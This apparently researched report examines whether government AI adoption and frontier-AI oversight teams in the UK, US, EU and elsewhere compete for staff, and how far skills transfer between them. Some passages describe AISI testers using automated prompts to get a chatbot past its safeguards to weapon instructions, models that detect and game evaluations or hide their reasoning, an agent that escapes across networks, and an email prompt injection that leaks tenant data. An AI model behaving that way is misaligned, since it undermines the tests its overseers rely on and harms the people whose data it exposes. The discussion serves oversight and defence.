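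Some people in the office do both kinds of work. Abate, the lead scientific adviser, covers both the adoption and testing of general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A head count that listed Abate under only one would be misleading.

EU institutions also need specialists for their own systems. For 2028 to 2034, they want 2,500 more staff in information and communications technology, a field that includes AI and IT security, according to heise online's *Commission calls for 2.500 additional ICT specialists for the EU*. If only 2% of them specialised in AI, that would be 50 people, more than the 38 enforcement posts. The European Data Protection Supervisor, a separate watchdog, handles internal AI governance by enforcing the AI Act's rules on the institutions' own systems.

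Even these figures leave out most adoption work in Europe, because the EU's 27 member states run the hospitals, tax offices and armies and employ the people who install AI there. A count of EU staff alone therefore overstates the share of Europe's government AI workers who do oversight.

National authorities also enforce the AI Act for many systems that the AI Office doesn't cover. They keep some cases that would otherwise go to the office, including those involving border control and financial institutions, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The Commission hoped that centralising the other cases would help member states that struggle to find specialists, since one team in Brussels can replace a separate team in each country.

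### Australia, Canada and Japan

The table compares the EU with three governments that have separate bodies for their own use of AI and for research on the risks of advanced models. A dash means the table lacks a figure, though the government may well have published one.

| Government | Leads on its own use of AI | Studies or regulates advanced models | Adoption figure | Oversight figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
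| EU | The institutions' own IT departments | AI Office | – | 38 staff in the safety unit and 34 in the compliance unit |
| Australia | Digital Transformation Agency and Department of Finance | AI Safety Institute | – | A$29.9 million, announced in 2025 |
| Canada | Treasury Board Secretariat | Canadian AI Safety Institute | – | C$50 million over five years, from 2024 |
| Japan | Digital Agency | Japan AI Safety Institute | – | – |

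All four governments in the table have given adoption and oversight to different bodies, though the AI Office also promotes AI outside government. Without adoption figures, the table can't show which government gives oversight the largest share of its specialists.

The oversight figures are also hard to compare with each other. Canada's funding averages C$10 million a year, but some of it supports researchers outside government, who would not appear in a count of public employees. The institutes in Australia, Canada and Japan cannot fine developers, so they do not need the case teams the EU is recruiting. A smaller staff in one of these countries could therefore reflect a narrower job, a lack of money or both.

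Australia has since created an *Office of AI* that fits neither category. It opened in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet on 15 July 2026 to coordinate the design of a national AI standard and "unlock AI training in Australia". The standard will include rules on energy and water use by large data centres and protections for copyright. Like the AI Office in Brussels, the office combines regulation with promotion, but setting water limits for data centres is neither frontier oversight nor government use of AI.

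## Do adoption and oversight compete for the same people?

Adoption and oversight teams compete for some of the same people, mainly senior engineers who can both build and test systems that run on frontier models. But both probably face more competition for staff from AI companies than from each other. They compete with each other more directly for government money, security clearances and the attention of senior officials.

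### Three possible relations

If adoption and oversight teams compete directly, they choose from the same group of candidates, so an engineer who joins i.AI is one fewer for AISI. If their labour markets are separate, the teams want different people, and hiring by one doesn't affect the other. If they share a pipeline, people who join government for one kind of work later move to the other, so hiring for adoption now could make hiring for oversight easier in a few years.

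| | Vacancies | Pay | Staff movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct competition | Oversight posts stay empty for longer when adoption teams are hiring, and vice versa | Each side matches the other's offers | Frequent moves in both directions |
| Separate markets | No link between the two | Each side follows its own outside rivals | Few moves |
| Shared pipeline | A burst of hiring on one side makes posts on the other easier to fill later | People may accept less for the job that gets them in | Moves mostly in one direction, after a delay |

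Competition from AISI can't explain most of the British state's difficulty in hiring AI staff. The IET's *UK plans for AI-powered civil service risk collapse under outdated tech* (2025) reported a parliamentary committee's finding that 70% of government bodies struggle to recruit and keep staff with AI skills. AISI has only about 250 staff in all, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, a job advertisement. i.AI barely grew between September 2024 and June 2025 while AISI expanded, which would fit direct competition but could also reflect the wider shortage.

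American vacancies are a poor test of whether adoption and oversight compete for people, because CAISI has had so little money to hire. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) reports that Tech Force attracted more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. If 1% of those people could do CAISI's work, there would be about ten for each of the 34 posts NIST wants to add. An expression of interest takes little effort and doesn't demonstrate skill, so the true number could be much lower. Still, a shortage of funded posts is a simpler explanation of CAISI's size than competition from Tech Force.

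The two British units offer similar pay at the top. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an open call for technical staff, lists five pay levels, from £65,000 to £145,000. i.AI offered up to £145,000 for a principal engineer in September 2026, according to a copy of the advertisement on a jobs site, Rodeo's *AI Engineer*. Both units add a "technical allowance" to an ordinary civil service salary. At AISI's Level 4, the base salary is £47,355, the same as the starting salary i.AI advertised for a recruiter in July, but the allowance adds at least £37,645.

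AISI and i.AI could have the same £145,000 salary limit because they competed directly for staff or because one department ran both units. Either way, the match shows that AISI has not been drawing the most senior engineers away from i.AI by advertising a higher salary.

There are no published figures on moves between i.AI and AISI. The people known to have joined AISI came from AI companies, the intelligence agencies and the EU AI Office, which suggests a separate market for oversight staff. Adam Beaumont came closest to moving from adoption to oversight, since he had been chief AI officer of an intelligence agency and presumably spent much of his time on the agency's own use of AI. But the press seldom reports on junior engineers who change teams, so there may be many more such moves.

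Nationality rules also divide the candidates. The AI Security Institute (AISI) hires foreign technical staff and sponsors their visas, according to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. i.AI's advertisements for recruiter jobs apply the usual civil service rules, which admit British, Irish and many Commonwealth and European citizens but generally not Americans. If i.AI applies the same rules to engineers, Xander Davies, the American who leads a red team at AISI, could not have worked there instead.

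The overlap is clearest in i.AI's advertisement for a principal engineer. In it, i.AI asks for experience of leading large AI projects, "ideally within frontier AI environments", and lists Inspect, a testing framework that AISI developed, among the tools. Such a candidate might well interest AISI too. However, i.AI also prefers knowledge of health, education or planning and a record of launching products, which would help little in testing a model for dangerous abilities.

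The shared pipeline has the least evidence behind it. In 2025 Meta gave the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, $1 million to place outside experts in i.AI for 12 months (Horton, *Meta funds $1 million search for AI talent to boost UK government*, 2025). The scheme repays employers up to £85,000 a year for each fellow's salary (C2D3, *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025*, 2025), so the grant could support about nine people at the full rate. But applicants must have a job that continues after the fellowship ends, so fellows are expected to return to their employers rather than move on to AISI. AISI could hardly accept similar help, because Meta would then be paying the people who test its models.

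### Are AI companies the bigger rival?

The table converts British pay at an illustrative rate of $1.30 to the pound.

| Employer or pay limit | Pay | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| i.AI, average for all staff, 2024–25 | £67,300 | $87,000 |
| i.AI, principal engineer, 2026 | Up to £145,000 | Up to $189,000 |
| AISI, technical staff | £65,000–£145,000 | $85,000–$189,000 |
| CAISI, average for the 34 posts requested | – | $146,000 |
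| Tech Force | – | $150,000–$200,000 |
| Top of the ordinary US federal pay scale, 2025 | – | $195,200 |
| Usual limit on US federal pay including bonuses, 2025 | – | $250,600 |
| OpenAI, software engineers, 2025 | – | $238,000–$1.34 million |
| Meta, software engineers, 2025 | – | $212,000–$3.7 million |

The i.AI average and the figures for OpenAI and Meta come from Fudzilla's summary of the Financial Times report. The OpenAI and Meta figures originate with the salary-tracking site Levels. The Tech Force range is from Global Government Forum's *US government launches Tech Force to bring in digital talent*.

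The average salary at i.AI was £67,300, almost double the civil service median of £35,680. That average covers everyone at i.AI, including designers and delivery managers, while AISI's range covers only technical jobs, so the gap between the two is not evidence that AISI pays twice as much.

A principal engineer at i.AI who moved to the top level at AISI would get no pay rise. At OpenAI, even the lowest-paid software engineers in the table earn about a quarter more than that engineer, and the highest-paid earn seven times as much. Mahmood puts median pay for software engineers at AI companies above $500,000. The employer's pension contribution in the British government narrows the gap slightly. At AISI's top level, it is worth about £21,600 a year, which brings the package to roughly $217,000. The company figures probably reflect mostly American pay, so an engineer who wants to stay in London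 may be giving up less than the gap in the table.

AI companies are AISI's closest rivals for staff, because the institute says it employs researchers and engineers who would typically work at them. In *Senior Talent Partner*, an advertisement for a recruiter, the Incubator for AI (i.AI) warns of losing exceptional people to "a frontier AI lab or a well-funded start-up" and does not mention AISI. But i.AI has an obvious reason to flatter its team in a recruitment advertisement, and many of its designers and product managers would never get an offer from OpenAI. Start-ups and ordinary software companies are probably a bigger threat to i.AI as a whole than frontier labs are.

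In the United States, CAISI's planned pay looks low even compared with other government jobs. The average salary for its new posts is slightly below the bottom of the range for Tech Force, which mainly recruits people early in their careers. An engineer with offers from both could therefore earn more at Tech Force, doing work such as modernising databases. But actual Tech Force pay varies, and War Force's starting salary is only about $126,000.

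Neither side can outbid the other by much, because the same federal pay limits apply to both. Agencies can add an annual bonus of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with OPM's approval. Someone earning $195,200 could reach $244,000 with the smaller bonus, but only $250,600 with the larger one, because of the overall limit on pay. OPM can allow "critical position pay" above that limit, which Mahmood suggests using for some AI jobs.

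AI companies also help the government recruit. Tech Force's partner companies nominate employees for it and promise to consider its recruits for jobs after their two years. That promise makes a government salary easier to accept, because it may lead to a much larger one. It also steers recruits who finish the programme towards companies, when some might otherwise have gone on to CAISI.

### What both sides have to share

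Adoption and oversight teams could slow each other down by using up hiring permissions, clearances or money, even if no candidate applied to both.

#### Hiring authorities

British civil servants normally have to win their jobs in open competition, but the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, can make exceptions. In 2024 AISI told the commission that the people it wanted were used to starting a job within about a week of applying. The commission responded with "Class Approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people without open competition as long as the jobs and the selection process met agreed conditions, including technical and behavioural interviews (Civil Service Commission, *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority*, 2026).

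The commission later raised the number of exceptions available to DSIT, the department that then contained both AISI and i.AI. Sharing an allowance can make teams compete, because an exception used by one is unavailable to the other. But AISI's hiring probably made hiring easier for adoption teams too. After AISI showed that the system worked, the commission extended it to other organisations, which it did not name.

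The US government's direct-hire authority for technical AI jobs, which OPM has approved through 2028, lets any agency skip much of the usual ranking of candidates. CAISI and an adoption team can both use it, and neither's use limits the other's. A proposal by Mahmood would let each agency head or chief AI officer hire up to 20 experts with more freedom over pay and procedure. But the Commerce Department would have to divide its 20 places between CAISI and its own AI projects, and a chief AI officer responsible for adoption might favour the projects.

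#### Security clearances

Vetting takes up staff time, so a large intake for one programme can delay clearances for everyone else. The highest American clearances, which give access to the most sensitive intelligence, can take six months to more than a year, according to a separate LawAI report on hiring for emergencies. Many clearances are open only to US citizens, which rules out a large share of the AI experts living in the country. If several hundred War Force engineers needed top-secret clearance at the same time as 34 new CAISI recruits, the recruits could wait longer even though no one had competed for their jobs.

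In Britain, i.AI's recruits need Security Check clearance, which normally requires two years of recent residence. Some AISI jobs need no vetting, so its technical staff can sometimes start work while i.AI's recruits are still waiting for clearance. For its most sensitive jobs, however, AISI usually needs people who have lived in Britain for at least ten years, so it usually cannot fill them with researchers who have just moved from San Francisco.

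Clearances can also help people move between the two kinds of work. A cleared engineer who leaves an adoption job is more useful to an oversight body than an equally good engineer from outside, if the oversight body accepts the existing clearance. Participants in the discussion that Hague and colleagues summarise wanted specialists to be able to move in and out of the private sector without losing their clearances.

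#### Senior sponsors and budgets

Jade Leung was AISI's technology chief while also serving as the prime minister's AI adviser. The adviser's work also covered public services and economic growth, so adoption and oversight shared one person's time and access to the prime minister. The Cabinet Office said the government planned to appoint a new adviser.

The July 2026 reorganisation tied adoption and oversight even more closely together. Responsibility for AISI and for the use of AI in public services moved to the Cabinet Office, under its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The government also put its AI Taskforce in the prime minister's own office to pursue growth, prosperity and "public sector transformation". Security vetting and the government's general recruitment service went to a new agency linked to the Cabinet Office. The same ministers and officials may now have to choose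 between a new AI tool for hospitals, with benefits that voters can see, and a larger testing team.

American agencies face a similar choice, because they pay Tech Force salaries from their own budgets. Mahmood wants Congress to give the programme $50 million so that OPM can cover a third of each salary, which would be enough for about 1,000 people earning $150,000 each. The subsidy would also make a Tech Force recruit cheaper for the Commerce Department than a specialist whom CAISI hires directly, but CAISI would benefit from it too if it took Tech Force recruits.

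### Britain's new AI headhunters

In May, the Incubator for AI (i.AI) was hiring two people for a "Founding Sourcing Team" to approach promising candidates instead of waiting for them to apply. According to its job advert, *Sourcing Partner*, the recruits will get to know people at start-ups, frontier laboratories and "hacker houses", where young programmers live and work together, and will run events for them. Applicants could expect the result of each interview stage within a week.

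The advertisement does not mention finding people for AISI, which has its own sourcing and recruiting staff. According to DSIT's *Senior Talent Partner*, the department also had central recruiters, who approached candidates for senior and digital jobs in areas including public-sector AI adoption and cyber resilience. DSIT therefore had at least three teams that might contact the same engineer.

Separate recruiters make sense if the teams want different people, since someone who knows the testing community well may know few product designers. But recruiting separately could also waste good candidates. AISI would want to hear about an engineer who turns down i.AI because they would rather study dangerous capabilities. AISI partly addresses this problem by telling applicants to its open call for technical staff that its recruiters may contact them about a job at "a related government team".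 If i.AI's headhunters did the same for AISI, a new adoption team could directly help oversight with almost no extra work.

### Borrowing experts from companies

A reserve would give the government access to people who aren't willing to spend two years away from their companies. LawAI and Mahmood both propose one, but for different purposes.

LawAI proposes a national AI reserve corps to respond to emergencies, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack or an AI agent that escapes and spreads across networks. The government would vet and clear the experts in advance, train them together, and protect their regular jobs as it does for military reservists. Frontier developers employ hundreds of safety and security researchers, and LawAI argues that the government could not afford to keep hundreds of its own at competitive salaries. Even the government's faster hiring routes usually take three to six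 months, which is far too slow for an emergency.

Each existing route also has a gap. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff and share the cost with their employers, but it excludes for-profit companies. Agencies can appoint people from companies as expert consultants, but these consultants may not do work that regular employees already do. Schedule A, the authority that Tech Force uses, allows a wider range of work but does not let agencies share the cost.

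Mahmood's Tech Force Reserve is mainly for adoption. Its members would work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies. It might begin with a $100 million programme at the Pentagon, which would pay for about 800 people if each earned the equivalent of $250,600 a year and worked half the year. The cost of clearances would reduce that number.

If both reserves existed, they would probably recruit many of the same people, so a specialist might be halfway through 130 days of work on military software when a crisis began. LawAI also expects companies to resist lending experts in an emergency, when they need those experts most. A single register of who is cleared, what they can do and where they are already committed would help manage the overlap between the reserves, but it would not make companies more willing to lend their staff.

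A reserve would be less useful for oversight, because its members would have the same conflicts of interest as the managers whom Tech Force draws from AI companies. LawAI also suggests retainer contracts with outside specialists, which would partly avoid this problem if the specialists worked for universities or independent testing groups. A reserve would also do little for routine testing, because CAISI needs people whenever a company finishes an important model.

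### A simple example of crowding out

Suppose 100 qualified people are willing to work for a government, and any of them could work in either adoption or oversight. Adoption teams employ 60 and the oversight body employs 40. If the government creates 20 more adoption posts and fills them from the same 100 people, the adoption teams grow by a third and the oversight body loses half its staff.

In reality some of the 20 would come from companies or universities and would never have considered oversight. Let A be the number of extra adoption hires, c the share of them whose hiring leaves an oversight post empty, and m the share who later move into oversight. The eventual change in oversight staff is:

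Change = A × (m − c)

| Assumption | c | m | Effect of 20 extra adoption hires on oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pool, everyone can do either job | 100% | 0% | 20 fewer |
| Only a quarter would otherwise have filled oversight posts | 25% | 0% | 5 fewer |
| The same, but a tenth later move to oversight | 25% | 10% | 3 fewer |
| More qualified people than posts | 0% | 10% | 2 more |

The formula leaves out timing, which matters a lot when models improve every few months. In the third row, the oversight body loses five people at once and may wait two years to get two of them back.

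Faster hiring can make the pool larger without training anyone. Suppose 200 qualified people apply and half give up while they wait, leaving the original 100. If only 40% gave up, 120 would remain, enough to fill all 80 adoption posts and 40 oversight posts. Many of the participants quoted by Hague and colleagues thought slow hiring was the crucial problem, because plenty of technologists want government jobs but drop out while they wait. Mahmood thinks attracting suitable people is harder than selecting them. Both may be right about different groups. Tech Force's early backlog suggests that slow procedures are a problem for ordinary engineers, while the few people whom OpenAI or Meta would pay millions are hard to attract however quickly the government hires.

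Adoption programmes hire so many more people than oversight bodies that even a small overlap in candidates could matter to oversight. If Congress funded CAISI's 34 new posts and ten of the people who would have filled them joined Tech Force instead, CAISI would miss nearly a third of its planned increase, though those ten would be only 2% of Tech Force's 500 recruits. If CAISI filled all 34 posts from Tech Force, the programme would lose only 7% of its staff. Tech Force can't take candidates away from these posts until Congress funds them.

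## Do skills learned in deploying AI transfer to catastrophic-risk oversight?

Software engineering skills transfer well from deploying AI to overseeing frontier developers, and experience of testing AI tools partly transfers. But deployment seldom teaches people how attackers work or how to tell whether a model is hiding what it can do. An engineer who runs AI services for a tax office could probably be useful at AISI within a few months, but a procurement specialist who wanted to test models there would have to learn almost everything.

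These judgements come mostly from comparing the two kinds of work, because there are few known cases of people moving from one to the other. Existing measures of the AI workforce don't help, because they often group together jobs that need different skills, according to *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, a report by the Georgetown University research centre CSET.

### A model evaluation from start to finish

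Suppose a developer gives AISI early access to a new model, and AISI wants to know whether the model could help criminals attack a hospital's computer network.

The testers begin by defining a precise threat, which means deciding who the attackers are, what they can already do and which part of the attack the model might help with. If they pick the wrong threat, careful work later won't make up for it. A professional gang can already write a convincing phishing email, so a model that writes one adds little danger. But a model that can navigate an unfamiliar network on its own could let the same gang attack ten hospitals in the time it now needs for one.

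Next they design the test. Built In's *Cybersecurity Engineer*, a job advertisement that appears to be AISI's, describes this work as building environments and challenges that measure models' cyber abilities. For the hospital test, engineers might build an imitation network with realistic weaknesses, ask a human expert to confirm that a break-in is possible, and decide what counts as success. They would also keep the solution off the internet, because a model may have memorised a published answer during training.

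The testers then vary the model's tools, instructions and computing budget to get the best performance they can from it. It is hard to know when to stop, because even if the model fails with 20 set-ups, a criminal might find a 21st that works.

Getting past a model's safeguards takes similar persistence. The Star describes four AISI experts asking a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and the chatbot eventually gave them a list of materials and step-by-step instructions.

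A score means little until someone has checked the transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did. The score may understate the model's ability because the test network crashed, or overstate it because an engineer accidentally left a password in a file.

The testers must also judge whether the model behaved differently because it was being tested. The AI Security Institute warns in *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a job advertisement for its Model Transparency team, that safety claims become unreliable if models can detect and game evaluations or obscure their reasoning. Testers can run the same task with and without obvious signs that it is artificial and compare the results, or search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Neither method is conclusive, because a model could notice a test without mentioning it, and a fake hospital will always contain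 some artificial details.

Finally, someone has to advise ministers on what test results mean. A result such as "3 successes in 10 attempts" isn't enough for a health minister to decide whether to warn hospitals. The adviser has to explain how far a result from a simulated network applies to real ones, as with Claude Mythos Preview.

### A public service tool from start to finish

Suppose a council wants an AI assistant to help its housing officers answer tenants' questions about repairs. The team starts by watching the officers work. It may find that they know the rules but waste time searching several systems, in which case a better search page would help more than a chatbot.

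If an assistant still looks worthwhile, the team chooses a model, agrees a contract with the supplier and gets permission to use tenants' data. Engineers connect the model to the council's policies and adjust its instructions until the answers are good enough. They test it on questions that officers have already answered, looking closely for mistakes that could leave a tenant without heating.

The engineers then link the assistant to the council's login system, make it usable for officers with disabilities, train the staff and launch it. They keep working on it after the launch because repair rules change, suppliers update their models, and officers ask questions nobody thought to test.

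The table pairs each step of the evaluation with the closest step in building the assistant.

| Step in the model evaluation | Closest step in building the assistant | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a threat | Find out what users need | Weak |
| Design the test | Write a test from old questions | Partial |
| Build and run the imitation network | Build and run the service | Strong |
| Get the best performance from the model | Adjust the model's instructions and data | Strong |
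| Check transcripts | Review wrong answers | Partial |
| Judge whether the test changed the model's behaviour | Compare the live service with the pilot | Weak |
| Advise ministers | Advise managers on whether to launch | Partial |

Even where the skills match closely, the aims differ. The council's engineers can stop when the assistant is good enough, while AISI's testers need to find the most a skilled attacker could do with the model. A housing assistant that is right 5% of the time is useless. But if each attempt at an attack has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts works is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A tester who has spent years improving typical performance might dismiss a 5% success rate as noise when it ought to worry a minister.

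The two weak matches have different causes. A live service often performs worse than its pilot, usually because real users ask different questions. The council's engineers have little reason to suspect the assistant of deliberately performing better in the pilot, so they get no practice in checking for it.

Deployment experience helps only partly in choosing a threat. Someone who has installed software in hospitals knows which machines are old, which ones doctors cannot do without and who would notice an intruder. That knowledge would make the imitation network more realistic, but it wouldn't tell the team what a criminal gang is likely to try.

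### How economists measure transfer

Skill transfer is how much the ability gained in one job improves performance in another. Labour economists can seldom observe it directly, so they compare the tasks that different jobs involve. In *How General is Human Capital?*, Gathmann and Schönberg (2008) used four German surveys, each covering about 30,000 employees, that asked which of 19 tasks people did at work, such as repairing, cleaning, teaching and planning.

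For each of 64 occupations, the two economists calculated the share of workers who did each task. For example, 91% of teachers taught or trained others, compared with 34% of bakers. Each occupation then had a list of 19 numbers, called a vector, and they measured the overlap between any two vectors, a and b, with the cosine formula:

Overlap = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The numerator is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two jobs' numbers for each task and adding the results. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths, each of which is the square root of the sum of that vector's squared numbers. The overlap is 1 if both jobs combine tasks in the same proportions and 0 if they have no tasks in common.

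Gathmann and Schönberg subtracted the overlap from 1 to get a distance between occupations, which averaged 0.24. The distance was smallest, at 0.002, from paper and pulp processing to printing or typesetting, and largest from bankers to unskilled construction workers.

They then compared these distances with the job histories of more than 100,000 workers between 1975 and 2001. People who changed occupation moved to similar work more often than if they had chosen at random among the available jobs. Wages fell by 12% for workers who lost their jobs and found work in a similar occupation, and by almost three times as much for those who had to move to a very distant one. Task overlap therefore seems to be some guide to which skills remain useful.

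These results support the method, but they can't show how far apart jobs in AI adoption and oversight are. The wage data excluded civil servants, and the analysis covered only men. It also sorted jobs into just 64 occupations. An i.AI engineer and an AISI engineer would probably fall into the same one, at a distance of zero, so a useful comparison needs finer categories.

### A worked example

The table shows how three jobs might divide ten units of work. The weights are illustrative, not measured. Each is the share of one person's work spent on a task, whereas in the German vectors it was the share of workers who did the task.

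| Task | Platform engineer, adoption | Evaluation engineer, adoption | Evaluation engineer, oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Evaluation | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Machine learning research | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Adversarial testing | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Biology or cyber knowledge | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Service delivery | 3 | 2 | 0 |

A platform engineer builds and runs the systems that AI tools depend on. This job and the oversight job share two tasks, and multiplying their weights for each task and adding the results gives (5 × 3) + (2 × 3) = 21. The two jobs' weight vectors have lengths of √38, or about 6.16, and √24, or about 4.90, and their product is 30.2. The overlap is 21 ÷ 30.2, or 0.70.

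The evaluation engineer from the adoption team scores slightly higher. The dot product is (3 × 3) + (5 × 3) = 24, the lengths are the same, and the overlap is 0.79. On these figures, AISI should prefer the evaluation engineer.

That conclusion depends on treating "evaluation" as a single task. If testing for usefulness and testing for harm count as separate tasks, evaluation adds nothing to either engineer's dot product. The platform engineer's overlap falls to 15 ÷ 30.2, or 0.50, and the evaluation engineer's falls much further, to 9 ÷ 30.2, or 0.30, so the platform engineer now looks like the better candidate.

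Evaluation skill probably carries over in part, since both kinds of evaluation involve writing clear scoring rules, running enough trials and noticing badly written questions. If half of it carried over, the overlap would be 0.60 for the platform engineer and 0.55 for the evaluation engineer, so the two would be about equally suitable.

The formula also gives the same overlap in both directions, although an experienced machine-learning researcher could probably learn to build a dashboard faster than a dashboard builder could learn machine-learning research. And it averages over tasks, even though one missing skill may ruin the whole job. For example, a biological test that nobody with knowledge of biology has checked could be worthless even if the software runs perfectly.

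### What employers ask for

Job advertisements give some evidence of what each employer wants. The comparison below covers 11 notices: eight from AISI, one for i.AI's principal engineer, and two from Tech Force (the Mission Engineer advertisement and OPM's description of the War Force job). For CAISI, it uses job titles from NIST's plan for 34 new posts instead of advertisements. A skill counts if the title or description makes it a clear part of the job.

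| Skill | AISI, 8 notices | i.AI, 1 notice | Tech Force, 2 notices | CAISI, planned posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 6 | 1 | 2 | Unclear |
| Evaluation | 4 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Machine learning research | 3 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Adversarial testing | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Biology or cyber knowledge | 3 | 0 | 0 | Cyber only |
| Service delivery | 0 | 1 | 1 | Unclear |

The sample is small and far from random, and AISI dominates it. Several AISI notices have closed, with deadlines between June and September 2026. The notices vary in detail, so a zero may only mean that the employer took a skill for granted. Some of the coding required judgement. For example, AISI advertises several jobs for "research engineers" and "research scientists" together, and these count as both software engineering and machine learning research. A job listing from Effective Altruism similarly distinguishes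 engineers, who build tools and infrastructure, from scientists, who design experiments and publish the results.

Even with these limits, the pattern fits the task comparison. Software engineering is the main skill that the adoption and oversight notices share. The clearest difference is that the i.AI and War Force notices both involve getting a product into use, while none of AISI's notices involves delivering a public service. AISI wants "relevant hands-on AI research experience" from people who answer its open call to work on controlling future AI agents. Building a council chatbot seldom provides that experience.

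Evaluation is the other shared skill. As well as the advertisement, the *About us* page of the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) lists evaluation engineers alongside its applied AI and platform engineers. Someone who had used AISI's Inspect framework at i.AI would already know how to set up and run a test in it, so they could spend their first weeks at AISI learning about threats.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) divides the work among specialists, which makes it easier for someone who has worked on AI adoption to fit in. Its job advert *Cyber Security researcher* describes a team of cybersecurity researchers, machine-learning researchers, research engineers and infrastructure engineers. An infrastructure engineer on that team can keep the imitation networks running while a colleague decides which attacks to imitate. AISI has also advertised for a senior software engineer to work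 on chemical and biological risks, which suggests it wants programmers even in a field where most of them have no training. It is unclear whether it expected applicants to know any biology.

Other jobs at the AI Security Institute are much further from adoption work. Its *Misuse Red Team* recruits specialists in attacking models' safeguards, and its *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* role is for a security engineer. An i.AI developer with a security background might qualify for the engineering role, but the red team requires practice in making systems fail, which most adoption work doesn't provide.

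LawAI lists the skills in more detail, though for emergencies rather than routine testing. One category, application-layer security, includes stopping people from hijacking a chatbot or getting round its safeguards, monitoring abuse, and securing the connections through which other software uses the model. An engineer who has run a public chatbot may have done all of this. Another category includes checking a model's security controls against official standards, which is close to what internal AI governance teams do. But deployment gives very little practice in LawAI's foundational research skills, such as working out what is happening inside a model.

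Shared programming skills may also become less valuable. AISI tells applicants for one management job that fluency with coding agents and similar tools, or eagerness to adopt them, would strengthen their case. As AI writes more of the code in both kinds of work, people will contribute more through their judgement about what to build or test, which is much less transferable than programming skills.

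Recruiters may struggle to identify people who could move from deployment to oversight. LawAI found that federal hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to assess specialists quickly. A manager who doesn't know the difference between the two kinds of evaluation could hire the wrong person because the word "evaluation" appears on their CV, or reject a good platform engineer because it doesn't. In Britain, Peter Wallich, a former senior AI risk adviser at AISI, told GovInsider that name-blind recruitment and standardised panel assessments can make niche technical talent harder to identify.

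### What careers show

The best-documented careers in government AI adoption are those of America's chief AI officers. Their duties include coordinating their agency's use of AI, promoting innovation and managing the risks of that use (GovCIO Media, *Who’s in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*), so they work on adoption and internal governance. The balance has shifted towards adoption under President Trump, whose administration concentrates on speeding up agencies' use of AI (Desouza, 2026, *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*).

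Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* examined 27 former chief AI officers and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers instead of redirecting them. If so, a chief AI officer who came from health data will probably return to it, and serving in the role does little by itself to move people into overseeing frontier developers.

The finding is about career moves, so it is only indirect evidence about skills. Some of the 27 might have been good at oversight but preferred other work or found no vacancy. CAISI is too small to have hired many former chief AI officers, even if all had been qualified. They were also senior officials, so their choices may be a poor guide to those of junior engineers.

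Travis Hoppe studied protein folding at the National Institutes of Health, moved into data science and became the first chief AI officer at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), according to GovCIO Media's *A Former CDC AI Chief’s Advice for Navigating Careers Beyond Government*. After 15 years in federal service, Hoppe is now chief AI officer at the company GroundVue. If Hoppe had gone to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) instead, the training in biology might have been more useful than the experience of running an agency's AI programme.

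Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, returned to the software company Palantir after leaving government (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026, *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government*). He may not have been a chief AI officer, but he is another example of someone returning to an earlier career after a government technology job.

Britain's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) says its former staff have gone to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as to the health service and the Ministry of Justice. This is encouraging evidence for transfer, because it suggests that some people who build government tools meet frontier developers' hiring standards. But i.AI doesn't say what jobs they took, and a product engineer at OpenAI may know little about testing for catastrophic risks. The list of destinations is also a recruitment pitch, so AISI's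 absence from it doesn't show that no former staff went there.

Adam Beaumont's move from GCHQ to AISI shows that senior officials can go from adoption to oversight, but it is weak evidence of how useful adoption experience is in general. Unlike a chief AI officer at a housing department, an intelligence agency's AI chief works among people who study cyberattacks and hostile states. AISI may have wanted Beaumont mainly for his knowledge of security and his standing in government. As interim director, he could also rely on AISI's technical staff to design and run the tests.

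AISI may already have better evidence in its recruitment files. Candidates for its programme manager job complete a take-home exercise and discuss it in a technical interview. If AISI uses similar exercises for engineers, it could compare the scores of applicants from adoption teams, security companies and universities. The comparison would cover only people who chose to apply, but it would measure their skills, unlike a list of former job titles. A follow-up of those hired after six months would show how quickly each group caught up.

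### From oversight to adoption

Knowledge also passes from oversight to adoption, apparently with less effort. AISI, for example, has trained more than 400 civil servants, using material that Wallich helped develop. Attendance doesn't show how much they learned or whether they now work differently, but Wallich reported strong demand, which suggests that other departments found the subject relevant.

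Wallich and GovInsider discussed the "lethal trifecta". Security researchers use the term for an AI system that can see sensitive data, reads material from untrusted sources and can act on other systems. Suppose a council's AI housing assistant can open tenants' files, read incoming emails and send replies. A malicious email could contain hidden instructions to send out other tenants' details. An engineer who knows about the trifecta might require an officer's approval before the assistant sends anything. Adding that check takes little time and no research experience.

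Inspect has also passed from oversight teams to adoption teams. i.AI can use it to test tools for teachers or planners without understanding bioweapons. Methods and warnings like these are easy to pass on because experts have already done the difficult work. Those experts could still find adoption hard. A red-teamer who joined i.AI would need to learn how to find out what officials want, work within departments' rules and keep a service running for years.

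### How much retraining would each role need?

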